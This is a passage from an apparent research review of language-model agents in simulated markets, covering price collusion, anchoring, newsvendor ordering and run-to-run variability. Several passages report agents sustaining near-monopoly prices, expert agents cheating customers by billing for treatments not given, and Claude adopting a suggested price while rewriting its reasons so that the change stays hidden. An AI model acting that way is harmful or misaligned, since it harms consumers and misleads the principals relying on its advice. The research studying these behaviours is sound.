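One experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit and to explore different strategies. The profit prompt added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt mentioned risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

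Pairs of agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 periods. Each agent earned 28.6 per period, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.8 if the two had acted as one firm. Pairs with the profit prompt charged substantially more and earned close to the maximum joint profit. Prices differed even though agents with each prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when Fish and colleagues asked whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more.

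Agents told that early profit is better than late profit also charged 1.69, although this instruction should have made undercutting more attractive. They mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before.

To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Fear of a price war therefore raises prices, but the effect of one sentence is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the Nash price and the joint monopoly price.

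The agents' actual reactions to each other also seem too mild to justify such high prices. In runs with the profit prompt, an agent responded to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price by about a tenth as much in the next period. If the cut lasted, the reaction would grow to about a fifth of the cut. Two sellers who expected only that much retaliation would do best to charge about 1.56. But this estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and a large cut might have provoked a much harsher response.

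The profit from high prices also depends on whether the rival charges them too. When Fish and colleagues gave one agent the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, the agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than its rival.

### Prices that even a monopolist would lower

When both sellers in this market charge more than 1.92, they would both earn more if they both lowered their prices. Sellers coordinating to maximize profit would therefore have no reason to charge that much, but prices rose above 1.92 in some runs with the profit prompt. Two sellers who both charge 2.00 together earn about 1% less than the maximum joint profit, and at 2.20 they earn 16% less.

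Losses of this kind can be invisible in average prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average. If both sellers had charged exactly that, each would have earned 32.5 per period, but each earned only 27.2. That was less than the GPT-4 agents earned with the undercutting prompt, even though their average price was lower. The GPT-5.2 prices must have been unequal, unstable or, in some runs, far too high.

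A price below the monopoly level can also be too high if the rival will not cooperate. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and all customers buy from the cheaper one. In one run, an agent faced a learning algorithm that used the agent's posted prices to work out what each of its own possible prices would have earned. The algorithm stayed one or two price steps below the agent and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The agent kept its price high for about 200 periods before lowering it.

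### Demand estimates that leave out rivals

Prices can also end up above the Nash price because sellers misjudge demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows how this happens with simple pricing programs that aren't language models. Each program fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, without accounting for what rivals charge. It then charges the price that would earn the most according to that line, adds the result to its data and repeats.

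In one of their examples, two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are

sales = 1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price.

The Nash price is 2/3 and the joint monopoly price is 1. Suppose that both sellers begin by trying random prices around 0.50.

At first, the two sellers experiment independently. The rival charges 0.50 on average whatever the seller charges, so the seller correctly estimates that it would sell 1.25 − p at a price of p. The best price under that estimate is 0.625, which is the actual best reply to a rival charging 0.50.

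The problem arises because both sellers now raise their prices at the same time. In each seller's records, the low prices date from when the rival was also cheap, and the higher prices from when the rival charged more. When a seller raises its price, it loses some customers, but some of them return because the rival has raised its price too. The seller doesn't know about the rival's increase, so it concludes that customers hardly mind paying more.

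The effect is clearest if the two prices always move together. When both rise from 0.60 to 0.70, each seller's sales fall from 0.70 to 0.65. If only one seller raised its price, its sales would fall by twice as much. A line through the two points gives sales of 1 − 0.5p at price p. The best price on that line is 1, which is the joint monopoly price.

In practice the prices move together only partly, so the first overestimate is smaller. But it still leads both sellers to raise their prices again, which adds more records of the two prices rising together. Baek and colleagues prove that this pattern sustains itself. If both sellers start with similar prices below the Nash price and experiment little, they end up near the monopoly price. If they start between the Nash and monopoly prices, they stay roughly where they began. More random experimentation brings prices closer to the Nash price,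 because it gives each seller more evidence unrelated to its rival's price changes.

The researchers also simulated a rental market based on data from Boston, with 801 apartments priced separately. Rents ended above the Nash level across a wide range of starting prices, and most of the increase came within 50 periods.

Each seller loses money because of its own mistaken belief but gains more from its rival's. In the example, each earns 0.50 when both charge 1, compared with 0.44 when both charge the Nash price. If its rival stayed at 1, however, a seller could earn 0.56 by cutting its price to 0.75.

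A language model agent that studies only its own prices and sales could make the same mistake, but in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, hiding rivals' prices had the opposite effect.

### What the agent sees changes what it charges

Bichler and colleagues started with Fish and colleagues' set-up and changed one part at a time, mostly using Gemini 3 Flash. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the joint monopoly price. In the original set-up, the agents' prices were close to 1.

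The score changed little whether the agent named any price it liked, picked from a list of 21, or gave a probability for each price on the list. The information it received mattered much more. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the score, as did replacing the period-by-period record with a summary of how each price had performed. When the agents had a summary, couldn't see rivals' prices, gave probabilities and made a decision only every 50 periods, the score fell to 0.13, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53. The five runs of each version varied a lot, so the sizes of these effects are rough.

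The agents' notes changed along with their prices. With a full record and visible rivals, 96–99% of the notes discussed the rivals, for example how to avoid a price war. With a summary and hidden rivals, only 3–6% did, and the agents wrote instead about which of their own prices had worked.

Hiding a rival's prices from an agent doesn't always keep prices low. In one run, an agent without this information competed against one that often charged close to the maximum. The first agent found that it still made sales at higher prices, and it raised its prices toward its rival's. It usually charged slightly less than its rival and took 71% of the profit in the last 100 periods.

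The low-priced agents could also be profitable. Against four standard learning algorithms, agents that received only a summary of their own results earned 71–72% of the total profit over 2,000 periods. They did this mainly by undercutting the algorithms, which were still experimenting with high prices. But when two such agents competed with each other, they drove prices almost down to cost.

A model's reasoning can affect its prices as much as the information it has. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), people and language models chose a pricing rule using a dashboard like those sold to online merchants. The rule determined the starting price and how it would change after the seller won or lost the sale, and it then ran for 50 periods against another seller's rule. Models that reason at length reached much higher prices than people,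 and many chose rules that match the rival's price. Models without reasoning more often chose to undercut the rival and ended up with low prices.

### Experts who lose their customers

Sellers can also charge so much that nobody buys. This is especially likely when customers can't judge what they need, as with a car repair. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market, with GPT-5.1 playing four expert sellers and four customers.

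Half of the customers' problems are serious. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves any problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only minor problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. Experts post a price for each treatment, and customers then either choose an expert or stay away and receive 1.6. Without further rules, an expert can supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

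A customer who expects to be cheated in this way expects to gain 5 minus the price of the expensive treatment. At a price of 3, the customer expects to gain 2 and should accept. At 4, the expected gain is only 1, so the customer does better by staying away. An expert who honestly intends to treat serious problems has to charge at least 6 to cover the cost, but at that price a customer who expects cheating expects to lose 1.

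In single-round markets, the GPT-5.1 experts mostly failed to attract customers, both with default instructions and when told to be selfish. The market worked when the law required experts to solve every problem. It also worked when experts were told to care about total welfare, but they then charged ruinously low prices.

Most markets also failed when customers could check which treatment they had received. Experts could have avoided this by charging 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They would have earned 1 on either treatment and had no reason to cheat, and customers would have gained 5 on average. Customers were partly responsible for the failure. Erlei and Meub found that customers looked at how high prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the expert, so they may have turned down honest offers.

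When the same market ran for 16 rounds, experts cut their prices until most customers came. Final prices were lower than in comparable experiments with people. However, experts that weren't told to care about others kept cheating.

### Why agents underprice in some markets and overprice in others

Much of the difference probably comes from what agents can learn from their results. In Bazaar, an agent that charges too much knows immediately that it lost the customer, and it sees the winning offer. An agent that charges too little sees only a profitable sale. It can find out that the customer would have paid $5 more only by raising the price until it loses a customer it already has. This lack of feedback would also explain why more reasoning reduced lost sales much more than underpricing. Showing agents the losing offers would directly test this explanation.

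In the two-seller markets of Fish and colleagues, an agent that prices too high still makes some sales, because the products differ and not every customer switches. The agent can also see its rival's price, and so can see when the rival follows an increase. Cutting the price could start a price war, a danger that is discussed often in the text language models are trained on and that the agents' notes often mention. GPT-5.1's experts in the single-round market initially had no results to learn from, and their prices fell once they were given some.

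A model can therefore err in different directions in different markets. Gemini 3 Flash was tested both in Bazaar and by Bichler and colleagues. In Bazaar, 60% of its regret came from charging too little. In Bichler and colleagues' two-seller market, where it could see its rival's prices, it charged about as much as a monopolist would. A principal who had seen only the Bazaar results might tell the agent to raise its prices, which in the two-seller market would push them above the level that maximizes the sellers' combined profit.

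## Experiments on anchoring: round numbers, suggested prices and average demand

The numbers an agent happens to see can also push its decisions up or down. A suggested price often contains some information, so an agent that moves towards it may be acting sensibly. The agent is anchoring only if it moves further than the information justifies. Most experiments measure how far agents move without establishing how much of that movement is justified.

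### Round numbers

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had pairs of identical models haggle over one item. The seller's cost was a random amount between 20 and 40, the buyer's value was between 60 and 80, and each side knew only its own figure. The seller made the first offer. In 100 games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 100 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the opening offers clustered at 50 and other multiples of 5, regardless of the seller's cost.

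Ignoring cost isn't always a mistake. Suppose the seller could make only one offer and knew the range of buyers' values. Every buyer would accept 60. Asking for 61 would gain 1 from each buyer who still accepted but lose one buyer in 20, each worth at least 20 in profit. The best offer is therefore 60 at every cost in the range. Opening at 50 earns at least 10 less, but these sellers didn't know what buyers would pay, so 50 may have been a reasonable guess.

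A clearer test needs a market where the best price depends on cost. If sales are 100 minus the price, the best price is halfway between the cost and 100. The table compares two sellers. One calculates the best price and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 5, and the other always charges 50.

| Cost | Best price | Rounded price | Profit lost by rounding | Profit lost by charging 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
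| 20 | 60.00 | 60 | 0% | 6% |
| 27 | 63.50 | 65 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 33 | 66.50 | 65 | 0.2% | 24% |
| 40 | 70.00 | 70 | 0% | 44% |

Rounding a calculated price costs a seller almost nothing, but using a familiar number instead of calculating can cost a great deal. An experimenter who saw only that a seller charged 60 when its cost was 20 could not tell whether the seller had calculated the price. The experimenter could find out by changing the cost, or by changing the currency unit, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer did.

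With real customers, the best price is often a number ending in 0 or 5. According to *LLM-SAA* (2026), people tend to give such numbers when they state the most they would pay. If many customers would pay at most 50, a seller keeps them at 50 and loses them at 51.

One survey in *LLM-SAA* separates this reason from a mere liking for round numbers. Respondents said how much more than a base price of 44 Philippine pesos they would pay for an upgraded product. Their answers were again mostly multiples of 5, so demand dropped just above 49, 54 and so on. A seller who understood these customers might charge 49, while one who simply liked round numbers would charge 50 and lose everyone who had answered 5. Some of those customers might have paid 50, though, since a survey answer can be a rounded guess.

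Models may favor round numbers because some numbers are more common in training text, but the cause is still unclear. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that models' numerical errors lean towards digits that are common in such text, and that removing the neurons behind this tendency corrected some of the errors. This is evidence that frequency affects which single digits models produce, but not that it leads them to round prices.

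*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. When they had to pick any number from a range, the instruction-trained models avoided round numbers and the base models did not. This result is also hard to explain by frequency alone, and it shows that instruction-trained models don't favor round numbers in every task.

Models may also set round prices because they are copying human pricing custom. The customers they simulated in *LLM-SAA* gave round answers just as real people did, so the models have learned something about this custom, but that doesn't establish that it is why an agent sets round prices.

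Ríos and colleagues suspect that the models skip the calculation and produce a familiar number, but they did not test this. *One Size Fits None* (2026) contains indirect evidence from investment advice. Between 89% and 97% of the portfolio percentages recommended by models in the GPT-5.4 family were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to 63–69%. The search may have given them more specific figures to calculate with, or shown them less rounded portfolios. For GPT-4o, the share fell only from 100% to 96%. A more direct test would compare agents that must write out a profit calculation with agents that only name a price.

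### Opening offers in negotiations

Human sellers can often get a higher price by opening high. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested whether this works on language models. They used 161 products from a dataset of online bargaining, each with a target price for the seller and one for the buyer. They ran 322 negotiations with ordinary instructions, 322 in which they told the seller to open above its target, and 322 in which they also warned the buyer about this tactic.

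The table shows how much the price rose when the seller opened high, as a share of the gap between the two target prices. The shares are recalculated from the buyers' published scores.

| Buyer | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ | 18% | 0% |

o1 and QwQ reason at length before answering. QwQ, which its developers built from Qwen2.5, was less affected than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. o1 resisted better than GPT-4o only when the researchers warned it, so its reasoning helped it respond to a known tactic but not to notice one.

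In 32 of the 50 cases Takenami and colleagues examined, GPT-4o reported being more satisfied after paying more, perhaps because the final price seemed like a concession from the high opening price. Like people, agents can report being pleased with an objectively worse deal, so a principal shouldn't judge a purchase by the agent's reported satisfaction.

Some of the effect may come from the common custom of splitting the difference. In Oh, Aghazada and colleagues' *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers negotiated for a camera that the seller first offered at either $550 or $520. The extra $30 in the opening price raised the final price by about $12 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and $15 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, close to half of the increase, but by only $5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A buyer that always splits the difference is easy to exploit, because the seller can get a higher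 price just by opening higher.

These are old models. For newer ones, Ríos and colleagues report that the first offer and the final price have a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that better reasoning has not removed anchoring.

The correlations are weaker evidence of anchoring than they look, because Ríos and colleagues expressed both the opening offer and the final price as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at a random price between 40 and 50. The opening offer would have no influence on the final price. But whenever the cost and the value were both low, both prices would be high on this scale, and the correlation would still be about 0.8. Claude's result could therefore arise without anchoring, and so could part of Gemini's.

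A first offer can also convey information about the party making it. In the supply-contract negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the opening and final quantities had a correlation of 0.911 when the buyer made the first offer, and a much lower one when the seller did. The buyers differed in type and had private information. A buyer that needs a large quantity will naturally ask for one and end up with one, so the high correlation partly reflects differences between buyers. The paper describes the anchoring on quantity as only moderate.

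*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gives stronger evidence of a problem. Its agents negotiated over several terms, such as price, type of car and service plan. An agent that cares little about price should give way on it in return for something else. But the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much the agents cared about price. The agents often knew what the other side wanted but failed to use that knowledge.

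### Does more reasoning help?

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested reasoning more directly by giving seven models business decisions with and without an irrelevant number. The models answered on a numbered scale. All seven models' answers shifted towards the irrelevant number, by an average of 16% of the scale's length.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce this or the five other biases in the study. Kraishan could compare the same model with and without reasoning for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which Takenami and colleagues could not do. But neither model reasoned for long. GPT-5.1 used only about 118 tokens (word fragments) per answer, whatever limit Kraishan set, so we don't know whether much longer reasoning would help.

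The two studies may also disagree because their tasks differ. A buyer in a negotiation has a target price to compare with the seller's offer, and a warning tells it how to interpret that offer. In Kraishan's tasks, a model had to recognize for itself that the number was irrelevant. Telling models to restate every number before answering reduced the bias on all five anchoring tasks, but only by about 1.5% of the scale, and the effect was not quite statistically significant.

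Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that shifted the models' choices in the same direction as people's. Describing the same options as losses rather than gains, for example, shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction from the way it tends to shift people's. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent has other human biases because it has this one.

### 350,000 price recommendations

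In the largest experiment on suggested prices, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 recommendations for the launch price of a single cotton T-shirt. The consultancy Charles River Associates published their study, *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, in 2026.

The models were told that the shirt cost $12 to make and that comparable premium shirts sold for $40 to $95. Without a suggested price, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini recommended $56.97. Claude recommended exactly $65 a third of the time.

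Cohen and Hage-Youssef then added a sentence in which someone suggested a price. They attributed the suggestion to seven different sources, including an intern, a manager and the consultancy McKinsey, and ran each combination of source and price 300 times. The table shows the average change in the recommendation across all sources. They based most of the suggested prices on each model's usual price, so the amounts differ between models.

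| Price suggested to Claude | Change | Price suggested to GPT-5.4 Mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | $10 | −$5.26 |
| $30 | −$4.35 | $26 | −$8.30 |
| $52 | −$5.38 | $47 | −$4.51 |
| $65 | +$0.49 | $58 | +$3.55 |
| $78 | +$6.41 | $70 | +$11.42 |
| $100 | +$5.40 | $90 | +$17.76 |
| $160 | +$5.20 | $160 | +$12.74 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | $1,000 | +$5.55 |

Claude's price moved a little under halfway towards suggestions that were about 20% from its usual price, but only about a seventh of the way towards $30 or $100. The absurd suggestions of $10 and $1,000 had almost no effect. GPT-5.4 Mini's price moved further, and the absurd suggestions still affected it.

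When the suggested price was $58, GPT-5.4 Mini's average recommendation rose to about $60.50. This can't be ordinary anchoring, because the recommendation went past the suggested price. The increase was largest, at $6.07, when the suggestion came from an intern. Mentioning another opinion seems to have raised the model's price whatever the number was. Compared with the $60.50 average, a suggestion of $47 lowered the recommendation by about $8, and a suggestion of $70 raised it by about the same amount.

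Whether these changes are mistakes depends on how reliable the suggestions are. Suppose an agent's own estimate of the best price has a typical error of s, a suggestion has a typical error of t, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate combination gives the suggestion a weight of

s² / (s² + t²).

If the suggestion is as reliable as the agent's estimate, the agent should move halfway towards it. If the suggestion's typical error is twice as large as the estimate's, the agent should move only a fifth of the way.

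When someone suggested a price of $52, Claude moved its own price 23% of the way toward it if the source was an intern and 68% if the source was McKinsey. The 23% weight makes sense if an intern's typical error is 1.8 times Claude's, and the 68% weight if McKinsey's is about 0.7 times Claude's. Both ratios are plausible, so Claude's behavior here might be sensible. The experiment can't show whether it is, because it has no demand curve and therefore no known best price.

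After a suggestion of $90, GPT-5.4 Mini charged 31% more than its usual price. If the suggestion were worthless, an increase that large could seriously reduce profit. In the one-seller logit market, where the best price is 1.80, a seller who charged 31% more (about 2.36) would lose over half of the profit.

The effect of timing is clearer evidence of poor judgment. In a second experiment, Cohen and Hage-Youssef had the models recommend a price first, then asked whether they were sure and mentioned the suggestion. Claude adopted a suggested price of exactly $78 in 15% of conversations when it saw the suggestion before answering, and in 98% when it saw it afterwards. For $100, the share rose from 0.1% to 64%. Claude adopted the $78 suggestion 95% of the time even when it came from an intern, so the source of the suggestion had largely stopped affecting its answer.

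The suggested price is just as informative before the first answer as after it. Moving all the way to that price makes sense only if the suggestion is always right. Every challenge included both a question about Claude's confidence and a suggested price, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Claude also changed its reasons to fit the new price. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a premium shirt. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and described the same shirt as a luxury product. A principal who read only the final answer would see a confident argument and no sign that the recommendation had changed.

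After up to five challenges, Claude adopted $160 in 83% of conversations, but adopted the below-cost price of $10 in only 13%. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted either price, but it accepted a suggested $70 in 32% of conversations after one challenge and in 68% after up to five.

### Stocking for average demand

Anchoring can affect how much an agent orders as well as what it charges. Economists study this with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much to stock before knowing demand, and any unsold goods become worthless.

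In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) used a product that sells for 12 francs and costs either 3 or 9. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, so it averaged about 150. When a unit costs 3 francs, the best order is 225. A seller with 150 units in stock should order more, because the next unit has a one-in-two chance of selling and so brings in 6 francs on average, twice its cost. At 225 units, the chance has fallen to one in four, and the next unit brings in an average of 3 francs, just enough to cover its cost.

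In general, the seller should choose the order for which

probability that demand is no higher than the order = (price − cost) / price.

The right-hand side is called the critical ratio. It is 0.75 when the unit costs 3 francs and 0.25 when it costs 9, so the best orders are 225 and 75 units.

Liu and colleagues had three models place orders for 15 rounds. For comparison, they also report the results of an earlier experiment with people. The expected profits in the table are for a seller who places the average order every time, with demand simplified to run from 0 to 300.

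| | Order at a cost of 3 | Expected profit | Order at a cost of 9 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,013 | 75 | 113 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 976 | 175 | −88 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 965 | 169 | −64 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 893 | 158 | −27 |
| People | 177 | 966 | 134 | 43 |

At a cost of 3, GPT-4 moved 43% of the way from average demand to the best order, GPT-4o 35% and people 36%. LLaMA-8B did not move towards the best order. These errors reduced profit fairly little because the profit curve is flat near the top. But at a cost of 9, any order above 150 loses money on average, and all three models ordered more than that.

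Liu and colleagues attribute the errors largely to anchoring on average demand. This fits people's orders, which lay between average demand and the best order at both costs, but it doesn't fully explain the models' orders at a cost of 9. An agent that started at the average of 150 and adjusted too little toward the best order of 75 would have ordered between the two, but the models ordered more than 150. The models hardly responded to the higher cost. When the cost tripled, people cut their average order by 43 units, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut theirs by only 7 each and LLaMA-8B ordered more.

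The models' explanations often mentioned a need for balance. At the high cost, they also cited the risk of missing sales, although each missed sale lost only 3 francs of profit and each unsold unit lost 9. In one such round, GPT-4o ordered 230 units after seeing high demand.

The pattern held only partly when demand was skewed, with a long tail of high values. At a cost of 3, the best order was 165, and GPT-4 ordered 168 and GPT-4o 166. But both had ordered between 170 and 182 at this cost under the other demand patterns, so the best order had simply moved close to their usual ones. At a cost of 9, the best order was 135. GPT-4o came close with 139, but GPT-4 ordered 164. Neither model could have calculated the best order, because the prompt gave only the average, the range and a rough description of the skew.

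Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, ran a similar test with other models. Their anchoring score is 0 for an agent that chooses the best order and 1 for one that stays at average demand. On this scale, the people in Liu and colleagues' comparison would score 0.64 at the low cost. GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, Qwen-2.5 about 0.7 and GPT-4o between 0.93 and 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.38, meaning it moved from average demand away from the best order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring, but its success did not carry over to a related supply-chain game, where it had the worst tendency to place orders that swung much more than demand.

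A prompt that encouraged careful reflection reduced Qwen-2.5's score to about 0.25. Kraishan found no such benefit from more reasoning, but the newsvendor problem has a correct answer that an agent can calculate. Giving models the formula also helped, but it helped some more than others. When demand ranged from 901 to 1,200, GPT-4o used the formula almost perfectly, GPT-4 stayed slightly closer to average demand, and LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,000 units whether the best order was 975 or 1,125. In another test with the formula, GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 225 but then ordered 210 to reduce the risk of unsold stock.

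The previous round's demand can also act as an anchor. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it had no bearing on the next round's demand, so there was no reason to follow it. But after ordering far too much or too little, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved their orders towards the last demand in more than 80% of cases under uniformly distributed demand, while people usually left theirs unchanged. Zhao and colleagues instead found that models followed recent demand less than people do. The results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues counted every move towards the last demand, however small, while Zhao and colleagues used the correlation between each order and the previous demand.

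Recent sales are useful when demand drifts. In EconEvals, GPT-5 lost profit because it followed falling demand too slowly. An agent that ignored the previous round's sales would do well in the newsvendor experiments but badly in that market.

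## What repeated runs of the same agent show

The stocking experiments compared average orders with the best order. Individual orders can vary widely around their average, and this variation lowers profit even when the average equals the best order.

### Why variation costs money

Because the loss from a modest pricing error grows with the square of the error, the average loss over many decisions is

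average loss ≈ k × [(average price − best price)² + variance of the price].

The variance is the average squared distance of the prices from their mean, and k is 2.5, as in the worked example for the one-seller logit market.

In that market, an agent that always charges 2.00 loses about as much as one that charges 1.60 or 2.00 with equal probability. If the principal asks several times and charges the average answer, this tends to bring the second agent's price close to 1.80 but leaves the first agent's at 2.00.

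| Agent's price | Loss with one answer | Average of two answers | Average of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2.00 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 1.60 or 2.00 at random | 9.5% | 4.7% | about 1% |

A principal who knows only that an agent loses 9% therefore can't tell whether to ask it more often or to correct its prices.

### How much luck a single run contains

In more complicated simulations nobody knows the best decision, so researchers compare the final results of repeated runs. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models ten times each in the same simulated market, where every agent managed a shop that traded across borders. Differences between models explained 64.8% of the variation in final net worth, and differences between runs of the same model explained the other 35.2%.

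These two figures are enough to calculate the reliability of a single run, which is the share of variance in single-run scores that comes from lasting differences between models.

- Dividing 35.2 by 135 (nine for each of the 15 models) gives a run-to-run variance of 0.261.
- Dividing 64.8 by 14 (the number of models minus one) gives 4.63. This is ten times the variance of the models' average scores, which still contain some luck. Subtracting 0.261 and dividing by ten leaves 0.437 for the lasting differences.
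- The reliability of one run is 0.437 / (0.437 + 0.261), or about 0.63.

Averaging several runs divides the run-to-run variance by the number of runs, so reliability rises to 0.893 with five runs and 0.944 with ten. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses 0.8 as the usual threshold for a reliable score, which Business Arena would reach with three runs per model.

If researchers ran every model once and then repeated the test, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of only about 0.63, and many models would change rank. Rankings based on five runs are much more stable. Pan and colleagues randomly split each model's ten runs into two halves and ranked the models on each half. Over 50,000 splits, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898, and the same three models ranked highest in both halves 98.7% of the time.

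The reliability is this high partly because the 15 models differ so much. Models with similar averages are harder to rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with $188,488 on average and GPT-5.6 Sol with $168,867, with standard deviations of about $67,000 and $47,000. If the results follow a bell curve, a single run of each would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead about 40% of the time. Ten runs of each aren't enough to tell which is better. If the gap stayed the same, it would take about 70 runs of each for it to be twice its standard error.

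A principal who runs only one business also cares about the bad runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but lost money in one of its ten runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never lost money. All 150 runs took place in one simulated market, so they show how much the agents' choices vary, but not how the ranking would change in another market.

### How a chain of firms amplifies small differences

Differences between runs can be much larger when agents depend on each other. In Amar's *MANGO Arena* (2026), four agents each run one company in a supply chain. A Retailer buys from a Distributor, which buys from a Factory, which buys from a Supplier. Customers buy about 12 units per period for 12 periods, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. In some games, a fire stops the Supplier's production for three periods.

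Amar divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand. A ratio above 1 means that orders swing more than demand, which is called the bullwhip effect. She ran the games with the fire twice for the model GPT-6 Luna, with the same prompts, settings and customer demand. The table shows the ratios.

| Customer demand | Retailer, run 1 → 2 | Factory, run 1 → 2 | Supplier, run 1 → 2 |
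|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | 11.0 → 13.6 | 88.6 → 132.6 | 8.0 → 134.2 |
| Series 2 | 6.3 → 8.5 | 6.9 → 113.4 | 6.6 → 94.2 |
| Series 3 | 14.2 → 14.3 | 83.1 → 52.2 | 94.2 → 28.0 |

In the second series, the Factory's ratio rose from 6.9 to 113.4. The ratio compares variances, so this means the typical swing in the Factory's orders became about four times as large. The Retailer's ratio hardly changed.

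A simple ordering rule shows how this can happen. Suppose every company has been handling 12 units per period and wants its stock, including units on the way, to equal three times the latest order it received. In one run, the Retailer happens to order 13 units instead of 12. The Distributor has to replace those 13 units and raise its stock by 3, so it orders 16. The Factory has to replace 16 and raise its stock by 12, so it orders 28. The Supplier would then want to make 76 units, more than its capacity of 60. The difference has grown from 1 unit to 64 in three steps, although customers bought the same amount as before.

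The agents in MANGO Arena didn't follow this rule exactly. They often ordered nothing and then placed a large order. GPT-6 Luna, for example, ordered nothing in more than half of its decisions. A small difference between runs could therefore also change when the next large order came.

This much variation can change a study's conclusions. In the first run, the fire appeared to make no difference to the Factory's ratio, but in the second it appeared to make the ratio about six times as high as in games without a fire. Some of the first run's games without a fire contained failed calls to the model, which the software recorded as decisions to order nothing. None of the games in the table had failed calls, so their differences came from the model's randomness. The pilot used only small models and three demand series, and a variance calculated from 12 periods is imprecise.

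*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same pattern in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise with a similar four-company chain. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst game. In another test, with Qwen-3 4B, customers always ordered exactly four units. The agents' orders still varied between runs, and the variation grew further up the chain and later in the game.

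Long and colleagues also tried to remove the variation by asking for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer. Neither this nor using the median helped. They conclude that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy. For example, the agents overreacted to unfilled orders and ignored stock already on its way. Errors like these would make even a small remaining difference between runs grow.

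The result doesn't rule out that averaging might correct errors in simpler decisions. If an agent answers 1.60 or 2.00 at random, the most common answer and the median of an odd number of answers will each be either 1.60 or 2.00. Only the mean moves towards 1.80, and Long and colleagues report no test of the mean.

Training Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains worked much better. It cut the model's average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the standard deviation of that cost from 26% of the average to 13%. A spending limit, which needs no training, reduced the costs of three other models by 25–41%.

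People are also inconsistent in this game, so variation alone is a poor reason to prefer a human decision-maker. Untrained Qwen-3 4B agents had costs 77% lower on average than teams of students. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, compared the variance of orders placed by models and by people. The median variance was 19 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 20 and 31 in two studies of people. The average was 39 for the model but 8,434 and 1,148 for people, so a few people's orders must have varied far more than the rest. DeepSeek-V3's median fell to 11 when the agents could share information. Models also varied less than people in Feng and colleagues' auctions.

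### The same tools but different numbers

Two runs can follow the same procedure and still reach different decisions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. Yagubyan then compared the sequence of tools the agents used across runs and the arguments they gave each tool, such as a name, date or search phrase. On a scale where 1 means identical, the tool sequences scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69.

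Part of this gap comes from how Yagubyan measured it. When two runs use different tools at the same step, the arguments they pass to those tools usually count as completely different too. The measure also requires exact matches, so a price of 1.81 would count as no closer to 1.80 than a price of 2.50 would.

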